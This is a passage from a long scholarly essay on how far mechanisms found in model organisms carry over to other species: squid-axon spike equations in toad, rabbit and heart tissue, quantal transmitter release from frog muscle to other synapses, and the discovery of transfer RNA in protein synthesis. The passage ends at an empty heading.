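Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from voltage-clamp records and then calculated quantities they had not used in the fitting, the best known of which is the speed of a travelling spike. In a moving spike, the current I into each patch comes from neighbouring patches and depends on how sharply the voltage curves along the fibre. Because the spike keeps its shape as it moves, its profile along the fibre is its profile in time scaled by the speed, which leaves the speed as the only unknown. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a value and solved the equation numerically. If the guess was too low, the voltage ran off towards infinity in one direction, and if it was too high, in the other. Only the correct speed brought the voltage back to rest.

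For an axon of radius 0.238 mm, whose electrical resistance and capacity they had also measured, the calculated speed of the spike was 18.8 metres per second, 11% below the measured speed of 21.2. They had not adjusted the calculation to improve the match.

Other calculated quantities were also close to the measured ones. The smallest displacement that set off a spike was about 6 mV in theory and 8 mV in the axon. The calculated peak conductance ranged from 31 to 53 mmho/cm² depending on conditions, and Cole and Howard Curtis had measured about 40 in 1939. The equations also reproduced the spike that an axon fires when a current holding its voltage below rest is switched off. The low voltage removes the block on sodium and shuts the potassium pathway, and both effects outlast the current.

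The calculations did not match the axon exactly. The calculated spike had too sharp a peak, because potassium conductance rose too early. The calculated exchange of potassium between the inside and outside of the axon was also too large, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain. They wrote that equations of a very different form might have done just as well, and that the success of theirs was no evidence for their picture of moving particles. Philosophers still dispute whether the equations explain the spike. Hodgkin and Huxley said that the equations in their present form applied only to the isolated squid giant axon. Changing sodium and potassium concentrations had similar effects on many other tissues, which suggested a shared basic mechanism, but spikes in those tissues had such different shapes that some of the constants had to be very different.

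### Toad and rabbit nerve

Most fast axons in vertebrates have a fatty sheath called myelin. At small gaps in the sheath, the nodes of Ranvier, the membrane is exposed and the spike is renewed. Bernhard Frankenhaeuser voltage-clamped single nodes in the clawed toad *Xenopus laevis*, and in 1964 he and Huxley used the results to calculate the toad's spike. They kept separate currents and gating variables that follow the squid rate equation, but refitted all the rates and changed the powers to m²h for sodium and n² for potassium. Because current in the toad did not increase linearly with the voltage's distance from equilibrium, they replaced the conductance terms with a formula for ions drifting through a uniform electric field. They also added a "non-specific current", which Hines lists alongside the sodium, potassium and leak currents in *Channel 3507-fh*, a database entry for a computer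 version of the model.

Mammals differ more from the squid. Chiu, Ritchie and colleagues (1979) voltage-clamped single rabbit nodes and found a sodium current and a leak, but almost no potassium current. The sodium current again fitted m²h, and it shut off faster than in the frog. So the rabbit's spike must end mainly because the sodium pathway closes and charge leaks away. Potassium current is one of the two main currents in the squid's mechanism, so a description that covers both animals must leave open how the voltage comes down.

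### Heart muscle

Purkinje fibres, which carry the beat through the heart's lower chambers, fire spikes that last a few tenths of a second, over a hundred times as long as a squid's, and they can fire rhythmically without any stimulus. Denis Noble set out to explain this as a doctoral student. In *The cardiac pacemakers*, Noble (2025) describes measuring two kinds of potassium conductance in these fibres with Otto Hutter, then combining equations for them with the squid's sodium equations. The combined equations produced long spikes and a steady rhythm much like those recorded in real fibres.

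Noble's 1962 model kept the form of the sodium current and split the potassium current in two. To make the model work, he had to widen the range of voltages over which sodium flowed far beyond what the squid data allowed. *Noble, 1962*, a page in CellML's library of published models, gives two possible explanations: heart sodium channels differ from those in nerve, or the heart has another inward current. Both turned out to be true, and the missing current was calcium, which keeps the voltage up during the long plateau of the heart's action potential.

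A second error lasted much longer. In the model, the voltage drifted slowly between beats because a potassium current gradually shut off, and most heart physiologists accepted this for about twenty years. *Pacemaking in cardiac tissue* (Carmeliet, 2019) recounts two observations that didn't fit. The current reversed direction at a voltage 5 to 10 mV away from where a potassium current should, and it disappeared when experimenters removed sodium. In 1980 Dario DiFrancesco used barium to block a different potassium current in calf fibres, and the reversal vanished. The current that remained was an inward flow of sodium and potassium that grows when the voltage falls. The apparent reversal had been an artefact of potassium running low in the narrow clefts between cells. The 1962 model had produced the right rhythm with the wrong current, so matching the behaviour of the whole cell was weak evidence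 about the parts Noble hadn't measured under a clamp.

### A potassium current for slow firing

The squid axon is poor at signalling by firing rate, because a steady current either fails to make it fire or makes it fire fast, within a narrow range of rates. Many nerve cell bodies fire at rates from about once a second upwards, depending on the strength of the input. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens voltage-clamped cell bodies from a sea slug and found currents like the squid's, with different constants, plus an additional potassium current that opens below the firing threshold and then shuts off. They described this current with an activating variable and an inactivating one, the form Hodgkin and Huxley had used for the sodium current.

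The additional current delays the next spike. The dip in voltage after each spike makes the current available again. As the cell drifts back up towards threshold, potassium flows out and cancels part of the input, which holds the voltage down until the current inactivates. With the new term in the equations, calculated firing slowed to the rates that Connor and Stevens saw in the slug. The new term accounted for slow firing, an ability the squid axon lacks, whereas the stretched sodium term in the heart equations had made up for a current that nobody had yet found.

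### Spikes without sodium

In 1953 Paul Fatt and Katz found that crab muscle could still fire, and even fired larger spikes, when they replaced the sodium around it with certain other compounds. Work on crayfish by Fatt and Bernard Ginsborg a few years later pointed to calcium. In 1964 Susumu Hagiwara and Ken-ichi Naka lowered the free calcium inside giant muscle fibres of the barnacle and obtained full spikes whose peak rose with the calcium concentration outside, as the peak of a squid spike rises with sodium. (Calcium entry also triggers the release of transmitter at synapses.)

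In 1981 Catherine Morris and Harold Lecar wrote equations for barnacle muscle. They kept the circuit, with its conductances and equilibrium potentials, but replaced sodium with calcium and dropped the high powers and the inactivation variable. The giant alga *Chara* departs further. Its spike begins when calcium rises inside the cell and chloride flows out. Because chloride is negative, its outflow changes the voltage in the same direction as a positive ion coming in. The sodium version of the schema covers neither case. A version that covers both can say only that some voltage-sensitive conductance drives the voltage up and that something else then brings it down.

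### Finding the channels

The 1952 papers described membrane conductances but not the structures that produce them. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that they contain no reference to ion channels. Hodgkin and Huxley began with the idea that a carrier molecule moves sodium across the membrane, but gave up the detailed version because it predicted an outward current before the inward one, and their records showed no such early outward current. They also left open whether sodium and potassium use separate pathways or a single pathway whose selectivity changes.

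Experiments with toxins in the 1960s showed that sodium and potassium cross the membrane by separate pathways. Tetrodotoxin, from pufferfish, blocks the sodium current and leaves the potassium current alone, and tetraethylammonium does the reverse. Researchers also used toxin binding to count the sites, and Mackey and Santillán put the density at about 20 per square micrometre of nerve membrane. With so few sites, each must pass a great many ions, which fits a pore better than a carrier.

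Another clue, from 1952, was how steeply sodium conductance rises with voltage. It increases by a factor of 2.7 for every 4 mV, so whatever controls it must carry about six electronic charges across the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley noted that the movement of these charges should itself produce a small current, but they had not seen one. In 1973 Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla blocked the ionic currents in squid axons and detected this small current.

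Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann supplied the direct evidence for channels with the patch clamp, which seals a glass pipette against a tiny area of membrane and records the current through single molecules. In 1976 they first recorded channels in frog muscle that open in response to a transmitter. In 1980 Frederick Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Each channel opens abruptly, stays open for around a millisecond, and closes at an unpredictable moment. Adding hundreds of these records together gives a smooth current like those Hodgkin and Huxley measured. The fraction m³h therefore corresponds to the proportion of channels open.

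The correspondence doesn't extend to every detail of the gating. In the squid equations, activation and inactivation are independent. Richard Aldrich, David Corey and Stevens found in 1983 that in mammalian cells inactivation depends only weakly on voltage and mostly follows the channel's opening. They also found that much of the slow decline in the total current came from channels that opened late. The squid equations can still give nearly the right total current, which supports the warning that a good fit was no evidence for the particles.

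### What the channel genes show

In 1984 Masaharu Noda, Shosaku Numa and colleagues in Kyoto used RNA to work out the amino acid sequence of a sodium channel from the electric eel, whose electric organ is packed with these channels. The protein is a chain of 1,820 amino acids containing four similar domains, each with a segment that has a positive charge at every third position. That segment looked like the voltage sensor that the 1952 calculation required, and later experiments confirmed this by removing some of its charges. In 1986 the group injected RNA for rat brain sodium channels into frog eggs, and the eggs produced voltage-dependent sodium currents.

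In 1987 Lily and Yuh Nung Jan's laboratory identified a potassium channel gene using the fruit fly mutant *Shaker*, whose legs tremble under anaesthetic. The gene codes for a protein like a single domain of the sodium channel, and four of these proteins assemble into a channel. The four subunits have some connection to the exponent in n⁴, but the match is partly luck because Hodgkin and Huxley stopped at the fourth power for convenience. Calcium channels, which Numa's group first sequenced in rabbit muscle, also in 1987, have four linked domains like sodium channels.

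The sequences fit a history in which a gene for a one-domain channel doubled to give two linked domains, then doubled again to give four. Domains I and III resemble each other more than either resembles its neighbours, and so do domains II and IV, which supports this history. The sodium channel family found in animals seems to have evolved from calcium channels, which would make the barnacle's spike closer to the older arrangement. The family is also older than nerves. In 2011 Benjamin Liebeskind, David Hillis and Harold Zakon reported a gene from it in choanoflagellates, which are single-celled relatives of animals. Mammals have nine closely related versions of the channel, which differ in how fast they inactivate and where in the body they occur.

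So squid, toad, rabbit and human axons use related ion channels to fire. But the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has lost its voltage-gated sodium channel genes, and for years physiologists thought its nerve cells did not fire true spikes. In 2018 Cornelia Bargmann's laboratory found that one type of smell neuron in the worm does fire them, using calcium.

### The sodium cost of a spike

The numbers can't be inferred from shared ancestry either, and one number from the squid misled people about the brain. Raising the voltage of a square centimetre of membrane by 100 mV takes about one picomole (a million-millionth of a mole) of sodium. In the squid, roughly four times as much enters, because potassium leaves while sodium is still coming in and the two currents largely cancel. Cells then have to pump the sodium out again, using one ATP for every three ions.

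The fourfold excess is real in squid, where Hodgkin and Huxley's calculated sodium entry agreed well with Richard Keynes's radioactive tracer measurements. In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin applied the same factor to rat grey matter and estimated that spikes take 47% of the energy it uses for signalling.

Henrik Alle, Arnd Roth and Jörg Geiger tested the squid factor in 2009. They recorded from mossy fibres, thin axons without myelin in the rat hippocampus, and measured the sodium and potassium currents that flow during a spike. Sodium entry was only 1.3 times the theoretical minimum, because the sodium channels inactivate quickly and the potassium channels open late, so the two currents hardly overlap. By these figures, a spike uses about a third of the energy that the squid factor implies, and the estimate for the brain has to be lowered.

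Some mammalian neurons use sodium less efficiently. In the same year, Brett Carter and Bruce Bean reported that pyramidal cells in the mouse cortex take in about 25% more sodium than the minimum, while fast-firing cells, including the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, take in twice the minimum. Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations can reproduce all of these values if the rates are measured in the cell being modeled.

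## Synaptic transmission, from frog muscle to other synapses

An action potential stops where its axon ends. To affect the next cell, the nerve ending has to get a signal across a gap, which is about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide between a motor nerve and a muscle. At most such junctions, or synapses, a chemical transmitter carries the signal. Physiologists worked out how this happens mainly on frog muscle, where the transmitter is acetylcholine. The steps are:

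1. An action potential arrives and raises the voltage inside the nerve ending.
2. The higher voltage opens calcium channels, and calcium flows in.
3. Calcium makes vesicles, tiny membrane sacs full of transmitter, fuse with the outer membrane of the ending and empty into the gap.
4. Acetylcholine crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the muscle. These receptors are ion channels, and they open.
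5. Positive ions enter the muscle and raise its voltage, often by more than 50 mV. This change, the end-plate potential, takes the muscle past its threshold and starts a new action potential.
6. An enzyme called cholinesterase breaks down the acetylcholine, and the channels close.

Frog muscle was convenient for much the same reasons as squid nerve. The nerve endings are easy to find under a microscope, and a muscle fibre usually gets its input from a single motor neuron, whereas a neuron in the spinal cord gets input from thousands of endings.

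### Electrical or chemical

In 1921 Otto Loewi stimulated the nerve that slows a frog's heart, then moved the fluid from that heart to a second one. The second heart slowed too, so a chemical must have carried the effect. Henry Dale's laboratory in London later found acetylcholine in animal tissue. *Minding the gap* (Bechtel, 2023) recounts that by the mid-1930s most physiologists accepted chemical transmission in the heart and other organs that work without conscious control. Many did not accept it for skeletal muscle or the brain, because acetylcholine acted slowly on the heart, while transmission to skeletal muscle seemed almost immediate. These doubters thought the current in one cell directly excited the next. People came to call the two camps the soups and the sparks.

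In 1936 Dale and his colleagues reported that stimulating a motor nerve released acetylcholine in skeletal muscle. The acetylcholine might have come from the muscle itself, so they used the arrow poison curare to stop the muscle from responding, and still found it. When they removed a muscle's nerve supply and stimulated the muscle directly, they found none.

The Australian physiologist John Eccles, the leading proponent of electrical transmission, was not persuaded. He conceded in the mid-1940s that nobody had stated the electrical hypothesis precisely enough to test it, and set out to do so, encouraged by the philosopher Karl Popper. His early predictions about excitation agreed with his recordings. Inhibition was harder to explain, because current spreading from an active nerve ending should excite the next cell. In 1947 Chandler Brooks and Eccles proposed that inhibitory nerve fibres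 act through a small intermediate neuron whose currents keep the motor neuron from responding. If so, an electrode inside the motor neuron should record a positive change in voltage during inhibition.

Within a few years Eccles had electrodes fine enough to try this. Lawrence Brock, John Coombs and Eccles (1952) recorded from inside motor neurons in the cat's spinal cord and found that inhibition made them more negative inside. They wrote that the hypothesis "is thereby falsified", concluded that a chemical must cause inhibition, and suggested that excitation was probably chemical too. Most of the remaining supporters of electrical transmission soon abandoned that view.

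The experiment had excluded only one electrical explanation of one kind of synapse. Bechtel notes that Eccles did not look for others. The step from inhibition in the spinal cord to excitation in general was a guess, and it was right for most synapses but not all.

### Miniature potentials and quanta

Around 1950, Paul Fatt and Bernard Katz noticed small voltage changes in frog muscle when nobody was stimulating the nerve. They occurred at random, and only near the nerve ending. An electrode 2 mm further along the same fibre did not pick them up. Katz's Nobel lecture, *On the quantal mechanism of neural transmitter release* (1970), gives their size as about 0.5 mV and their usual rate as about one a second, though the rate varies widely from one ending to another. Fatt and Katz published a full account in 1952. In one fibre the average interval was 221 milliseconds, and the intervals were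 distributed as expected if each event was independent of the one before.

These miniature end-plate potentials had the same sharp rise and slow decay as the full end-plate potential but were about a hundredth of its size. Small doses of acetylcholine applied to the muscle changed the voltage smoothly, without 0.5 mV steps, so single molecules must have much smaller effects, and each miniature potential had to come from many molecules acting together. Curare, which competes with acetylcholine for the receptors, made the miniature potentials smaller but not less frequent. Byrne, in *Mechanisms of Neurotransmitter Release*, estimates that one packet contains about 10,000 molecules, enough to open some 1,000 channels.

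Nerve endings release less transmitter if the surrounding fluid contains less calcium or more magnesium. When Fatt and Katz weakened transmission this way, the end-plate potential varied from one stimulus to the next in steps about the size of a miniature potential, and sometimes failed to appear at all. In *Quantal components of the end-plate potential*, José del Castillo and Katz (1954) proposed a testable hypothesis that a nerve ending releases transmitter only in whole packets, or quanta, and that the packets it releases after an impulse are the same kind that escape at random when it is at rest. By Katz's account, an impulse raises the rate of release from about one packet a second to a few hundred within a millisecond.

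Suppose that a nerve ending has n units, and that each releases a quantum with probability p when an impulse arrives. The average number of quanta per impulse, m, is then np. Neither n nor p could be measured directly. But if n is large and p is small, the chance of releasing exactly x quanta depends only on m:

P(x) = e^(−m) m^x / x!

This is the Poisson rule, which also describes how many atoms in a lump of radioactive material decay in a given second. It allows two separate estimates of m:

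- m = average end-plate potential ÷ average miniature potential
- m = ln(number of trials ÷ number of failures)

The second formula comes from setting x to zero, which gives P(0) = e^(−m). It uses only the number of failures, whereas the first uses only the sizes of the responses. The two would not obviously agree unless the miniature potential is the unit of release and the number of units follows the Poisson rule. In del Castillo and Katz's frog muscles, they agreed closely.

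### Counting failures in cat muscle

Ian Boyd and Martin (1956), in *The end-plate potential in mammalian muscle*, repeated the test on a thin muscle from the cat's hind leg, in fluid containing enough magnesium to block most release. In one fibre the average response to the nerve was about 0.93 mV and the average miniature potential about 0.4 mV, which makes m about 2.33. They had stimulated the nerve 198 times. The Poisson rule then predicts:

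| Quanta released | Probability | Expected in 198 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.205 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 24 |
| 5 or more | 0.087 | 17 |

Boyd and Martin saw 18 failures in 198 trials, which gives m = ln(198 ÷ 18) = 2.40, compared with 2.33 from the sizes of the potentials. The match is a little closer than the hypothesis needs, since chance alone would shift the number of failures by about four either way.

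They could not count the other rows as easily, because quanta vary somewhat in size and a response to one large quantum can look like a response to two small ones. Instead they calculated how the sizes should be spread, using a method that *Junctional Transmission II. Presynaptic Mechanisms* describes. For each number of quanta, they drew a bell curve whose mean and variance were that number times the mean and variance of the miniature potentials, and weighted it by the Poisson probability of that number. The sum of these curves fitted the recorded responses, which had peaks at one, two, three and four times the miniature size.

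The test works only when release is low. In a healthy muscle the response contains so many quanta that the steps disappear. The quanta also stop adding linearly, because each one has less effect as the muscle's voltage approaches the level at which no net current flows through the receptors. Dividing the 50 mV response by 0.5 mV per quantum therefore gives an underestimate of 100 quanta. Katz's figure was a few hundred.

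### What calcium does

The experiments with low calcium did not show where or when calcium acts. Katz and Ricardo Miledi bathed a frog muscle in calcium-free fluid and placed a pipette filled with calcium chloride against one spot on the junction. While a voltage on the pipette held the calcium in, the nerve impulse still reached the ending, but none of six stimuli caused release. When they let a little calcium leak out, three of six stimuli released a quantum. With more calcium, five of six released one or more quanta, and when they held the calcium back again, release stopped.

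In another version they gave a brief pulse of calcium. The pulse worked if it came just before the stimulus but not if it came just after, so calcium has to be present when the voltage rises.

Frederick Dodge and Rami Rahamimoff found in 1967 that at low calcium concentrations, the frog's end-plate potential rises with about the fourth power of the concentration (they measured an exponent of about 3.9). Doubling the calcium therefore makes the response about 15 times as large. The simplest explanation is that about four calcium ions must act together to release a quantum, but as with the squid equations, the fit alone doesn't prove this.

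Frog nerve endings are too small to insert an electrode into easily, so Katz and Miledi switched to a squid synapse where both the nerve ending and the next cell are large enough. They blocked sodium channels with tetrodotoxin, which prevented action potentials, and used an electrode to raise the voltage of the ending. The ending still released transmitter, so release needs the voltage change but not the sodium that normally enters with it. In the range where release began, each extra 7.5 mV made the response in the next cell ten times as large.

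Very large voltage steps gave the best evidence that calcium has to enter the nerve ending. At calcium's equilibrium potential, calcium does not flow in even through open channels. When Katz and Miledi stepped the voltage to that level, they saw little or no release during the step and a burst when it ended. That is what should happen if channels opened during the step and calcium rushed in when it ended, before they closed.

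Miledi and Clarke Slater had already tested the hypothesis directly in 1966 by injecting calcium into the squid nerve ending. They saw no response, which left open the possibility that calcium acted on the outside. When Miledi tried again in 1973, the injection caused irregular bursts of transmitter release. The calcium hypothesis needed evidence from both animals. Experimenters found the quanta in the frog, and in the squid they could control the voltage on one side of the synapse while recording from the other.

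### Crayfish, spinal cord and brainstem

In 1961 Josef Dudel and Stephen Kuffler found miniature potentials and quantal release in crayfish muscle, where the excitatory transmitter is glutamate. They also used quantal analysis for a new purpose, to find where an inhibitory nerve acts. Crayfish muscle has inhibitory nerves as well as excitatory ones, and stimulating an inhibitory nerve about three milliseconds before the excitatory one greatly reduced the muscle's response. Quantal analysis showed that the excitatory nerve was releasing fewer quanta, each with its usual effect. The inhibitory nerve was therefore acting on the excitatory nerve's endings as well as on the muscle.

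Neurons in the spinal cord were much harder to study. *Presynaptic Black Box Opened by Pioneers at Biophysics Department* (Takahashi, 2019) describes how physiologists had seen small voltage blips in these cells but attributed them to nearby neurons firing. In 1963 Katz and Miledi blocked transmission in a frog's spinal cord with magnesium or potassium, and the blips continued. Some went up and some went down, as expected if both excitatory and inhibitory endings leak quanta. Other researchers later found such blips in cats and then rats. The rat blips disappeared when Takahashi added strychnine, which blocks receptors for the inhibitory transmitter glycine.

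Miniature potentials in a spinal neuron come from many different endings and may differ in size, so they can't be used as the unit for a response to one particular nerve fibre. Motoy Kuno showed in 1964 that many responses in the cat's spinal cord varied as the Poisson rule predicts, but he could not repeat both halves of the frog test. John Nicholls and Bruce Wallace did so in 1978 at an inhibitory synapse in the leech. Yoshinori Sahara and Takahashi repeated them in the mammalian brain only in 2001, 47 years after del Castillo and Katz. They used the calyx of Held, an unusually large nerve ending in the brainstem's hearing pathway. Its target cell has only one large excitatory input, so almost all of its miniature currents come from the same ending. The two estimates of m agreed there too.

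Work on the calyx also helped to settle what a quantum is. Electron microscopists had found vesicles in nerve endings in the 1950s, and Katz argued that each vesicle holds one quantum. In 1979 John Heuser, Thomas Reese and their colleagues froze frog muscle within milliseconds of a nerve impulse and found about as many vesicles opening as quanta released. At the calyx, Takahashi's group raised the concentration of glutamate inside the ending, and the miniature currents became larger. Vesicles with little or no transmitter still fused normally. The calyx experiments suggest that vesicles constantly exchange transmitter with the fluid around them, which would explain an old observation against the vesicle hypothesis. An enzyme that destroys acetylcholine, injected into a nerve ending of the sea slug *Aplysia*, had gradually weakened transmission, although it should not have been able to reach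 acetylcholine inside a vesicle. With constant exchange, the vesicles would slowly empty as the enzyme destroyed the acetylcholine outside them.

### Exceptions

In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter published recordings from both sides of a giant synapse that crayfish use to escape from danger. Current passed directly from one cell into the other with a delay of about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas a chemical synapse at a similar temperature usually takes half a millisecond or more. Current that raised the voltage passed easily from the nerve to the motor fibre but hardly at all the other way. Biologists have since found electrical synapses in many animals, including in the brains of mammals, and some synapses use both electrical and chemical transmission. At an electrical synapse, channels join the two cells, and there is no transmitter, vesicle or receptor. Such a synapse doesn't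 fit the chemical schema, so the sparks were right about a minority of synapses.

They were even right about one case of inhibition. In 1963 Taro Furukawa and Furshpan found that currents from nearby fibres can inhibit, without any transmitter, the large neuron that triggers a goldfish's escape. Brooks and Eccles had proposed broadly this kind of effect for the spinal cord.

The Poisson rule has a narrower scope than quantal release. It holds when p is small, and a low-calcium bath makes sure of that. *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* fits 328 early responses from frog muscle with the more general binomial rule, which keeps n and p separate:

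P(x) = n! / (x!(n − x)!) × p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

The best fit is n = 42 and p = 0.013. With these values the binomial rule predicts failures in 57.7% of trials and the Poisson rule predicts 57.9%, a difference too small for any experiment of that size to detect.

The two rules diverge at higher values of p, because a nerve ending that releases nearly everything it can will give nearly the same response every time. *Change of statistical parameters of transmitter release during various kinetic tests* (1979) reports an average response of 40 to 45 quanta in rat diaphragm muscle with its release left intact, and the binomial fit put p between 0.82 and 0.90. For 42 quanta, the Poisson rule predicts a typical scatter of about 6.5 quanta from one impulse to the next. The binomial rule with p at 0.85 predicts about 2.5, and it described the results well. In crayfish muscle, both rules would have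 fit where p was 0.044, but only the binomial rule fit where p was 0.49.

Even when a binomial model fits well, its parameters may not correspond to physical quantities. In the same rat muscles, p estimated from how fast the response declined during a rapid series of stimuli was 0.03 to 0.05, less than a tenth of the fitted value. The two methods may count different things, such as release sites in one case and stored vesicles in the other.

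At a frog's end plate, the vesicles released by an impulse are spread over hundreds of sites, but many brain synapses have just one site. For years many researchers thought that a single site could release at most one vesicle per impulse. In 2001 Jacques Wadiche and Craig Jahr tested this in the rat cerebellum with a weak blocker that glutamate can displace from the receptors, so that it works less well when more glutamate reaches them. When they raised the chance of release, the blocker became less effective, so each site must have been receiving glutamate from more than one vesicle. Glutamate from several vesicles released together can also occupy nearly all the receptors, in which case another vesicle adds almost nothing to the response. The response at such a synapse no longer grows in equal steps, even though glutamate release still does.

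### Release proteins in yeast and nerve

Katz could say that calcium makes vesicles fuse with the membrane, but not which molecules do it. Three lines of research, two of them unrelated to nerves, identified those molecules.

Peter Novick and Randy Schekman studied baker's yeast, which uses vesicles to carry enzymes out of the cell and to add new membrane as it grows. A yeast cell that cannot secrete keeps making protein without getting larger, so it becomes denser. They spun mutant cells in a centrifuge and collected the dense ones. By 1980 they had found 23 genes needed for secretion, and cells with mutations in some of these genes filled up with vesicles that could not fuse.

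James Rothman's laboratory took a biochemical approach, mixing membranes from broken mammalian cells in a test tube and measuring how proteins moved between them in vesicles. A chemical that disables certain proteins stopped the movement, and in 1988 the group purified a protein that restored it, which they called NSF. A year later they found that NSF was the mammalian version of the protein made by one of the yeast genes, *SEC18*, and that the yeast protein could replace NSF in the mammalian mixture. A second protein, SNAP, which attaches NSF to membranes, matched another yeast gene, *SEC17*.

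In 1993 Thomas Söllner, Rothman and their colleagues used NSF and SNAP as bait in an extract of cow brain and pulled out three proteins that neuroscientists already knew from synapses. Synaptobrevin sits on the vesicle, and syntaxin and SNAP-25 (unrelated to SNAP, despite the name) sit on the membrane of the nerve ending. Yeast has a counterpart of each and needs them for secretion.

The toxins that cause tetanus and botulism provided evidence that nerve endings need these proteins to release transmitter, which binding to the bait had not proved. The toxins block release while leaving the nerve impulse intact. In 1992 and 1993 Cesare Montecucco's group in Padua, Reinhard Jahn's group and others found that the toxins are enzymes that cut specific proteins, the same three that Rothman's group had found. Tetanus toxin and one type of botulinum toxin cut synaptobrevin, another botulinum toxin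 cuts SNAP-25, and a third cuts syntaxin.

The three proteins wind around each other, which pulls the vesicle against the membrane. In 1998 Rothman's laboratory put the vesicle protein into one set of artificial membrane bubbles and its partners into another, and the bubbles fused with no other proteins present. Fusion took many minutes, whereas a nerve ending can release transmitter in under a millisecond. In 1996 Andreas Mayer, William Wickner and Albert Haas showed that in yeast NSF acts before the membranes meet, rather than driving fusion as Rothman's group had first suggested. NSF mainly pulls apart proteins left wound together from earlier rounds of fusion so that the cell can use them again.

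Yeast has only part of the mechanism. Its vesicles generally fuse soon after they arrive, while a nerve ending holds vesicles ready until calcium triggers their fusion. Nerve endings do this with synaptotagmin, a calcium-binding vesicle protein that yeast lacks. In 1994 Thomas Südhof's laboratory and its collaborators reported that neurons from mice without the main form of synaptotagmin lose the fast burst of release after an impulse, although a slower, less regular release continues. Yeast and nerve cells share the machinery for fusion, but the calcium trigger that Katz and Miledi studied is much less widespread.

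## Protein synthesis, from cell extracts to nearly all life

Protein synthesis, in which cells use the information in their genes to make proteins, has by far the widest scope of the four mechanisms. Biologists tested that scope by mixing parts of the protein-making machinery from different species in one test tube.

Most proteins are a few hundred amino acids long, and cells build nearly all of them from the same 20 kinds. The DNA that sets their order has four bases, adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine (A, C, G and T). In transcription, an enzyme called RNA polymerase opens the double helix at the start of a gene and moves along one strand, building a matching strand of RNA. G pairs with C and A pairs with T, except that RNA has uracil (U) instead of thymine. The finished copy is messenger RNA.

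Translation takes place on ribosomes, large particles of RNA and protein. A ribosome moves along the messenger three bases at a time, and each group of three is a codon. Four bases can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 codons. In the standard code, 61 of them stand for amino acids and three (UAA, UAG and UGA) mean "stop". Most amino acids have more than one codon.

Transfer RNAs connect the codons to the amino acids. Each is a folded chain of roughly 75 to 90 bases, with an amino acid attached at one end and three exposed bases, the anticodon, at the other. Enzymes, generally one for each amino acid, load the right amino acid onto the right transfer RNA. When an anticodon pairs with the codon in the ribosome, the ribosome joins the amino acid to the growing chain and moves to the next codon. At a stop codon, a protein normally binds instead of a transfer RNA, and the ribosome releases the finished chain.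 So what a codon means depends mainly on the transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them, and a species with different ones could have a different code.

### How two fields met at transfer RNA

Biochemists came to protein synthesis partly through cancer research. Rheinberger's *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* describes how money for cancer research and newly available radioactive amino acids supported much of the work after 1945, which is why so much of it used rat liver instead of bacteria. Paul Zamecnik's group at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston gave radioactive amino acids to slices of liver and measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein. A chemical that stops cells from making ATP also stopped the amino acids from being built into protein, so protein synthesis needs energy.

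Nobody could take a slice apart to see which components mattered. Philip Siekevitz, in Zamecnik's group, therefore ground up the liver and separated it into fractions in a centrifuge. No fraction worked alone, but the recombined mixture did. By 1953 the group had narrowed the essentials to two fractions and a supply of ATP. One fraction contained the ribosomes and the other contained soluble enzymes. Mahlon Hoagland then found that the soluble enzymes first activate each amino acid by joining it to AMP, a piece of the ATP molecule:

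amino acid + ATP → amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate

Biochemists' usual schema for building a large molecule led them to expect an unstable intermediate, which the starting materials use energy to form and which then reacts to give the product. Darden points out that this schema had no place for RNA, which is neither a starting material nor a product. Late in 1955, while testing whether his mixture made RNA, Zamecnik ran a parallel experiment with radioactive leucine, an amino acid, and found that the leucine had attached to RNA in the soluble fraction. Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson reported in 1957 that the amino acid later moves from this RNA, now called transfer RNA, into protein.

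Molecular biologists had started from the structure of DNA. In 1953 the physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped holes in the double helix. Three bases would fix the shape of each hole, giving exactly 20 shapes. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the helix, thought this chemically implausible because the bases offer a pattern of weak hydrogen bonds but no surface that could distinguish valine from leucine, two similar oily amino acids. Gamow's holes also overlapped, so each base pair would help determine two neighbouring amino acids. The few known protein sequences did not fit the resulting limits on which amino acids could be neighbours.

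Early in 1955 Crick sent an alternative to the RNA Tie Club, a small group of scientists Gamow had gathered to work on the code. He proposed that an enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which then pairs with the nucleic acid. There would be about 20 adaptors and 20 enzymes. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, found little sign that the proposal persuaded anyone at first. James Watson replied, "Dislike adapters." Hoagland and others were discovering such enzymes in 1956, but Sydney Brenner, who named the hypothesis, recalled much later that biochemists at a London meeting that year called it ridiculous, saying they would already have discovered the 20 enzymes if they existed.

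Crick and Zamecnik both attended a conference in New Hampshire that summer, but Zamecnik left before Crick spoke. Watson told Hoagland about the adaptor hypothesis at the end of 1956, and Crick learned of transfer RNA when he visited Boston in January 1957. Hoagland saw the connection almost at once. Crick didn't fully accept it, because he had imagined an adaptor of three bases or a few more, and Zamecnik had measured transfer RNA at about 60 bases. Crick suggested that the loading enzymes cut it into triplets. The Boston group looked for such fragments until 1960 and found none. Crick was right about the adaptor's function and composition but wrong about its size.

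Darden and Craver (2002), in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, describe the discovery as an exchange between two fields that filled gaps in one mechanism. On Darden's account, the biochemists reasoned backwards from the finished protein to free amino acids and the intermediate between them, while the molecular biologists reasoned forwards from DNA. Fry says that Zamecnik's group had no guiding theory and worked by taking the cell's machinery apart. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Darden offers her strategies as ones that scientists could have used, whether or not they did. Reasoning backwards leads to activated amino acids but not to RNA, which the biochemists found by accident and only the molecular biologists had a reason to expect.

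### Reading artificial messages

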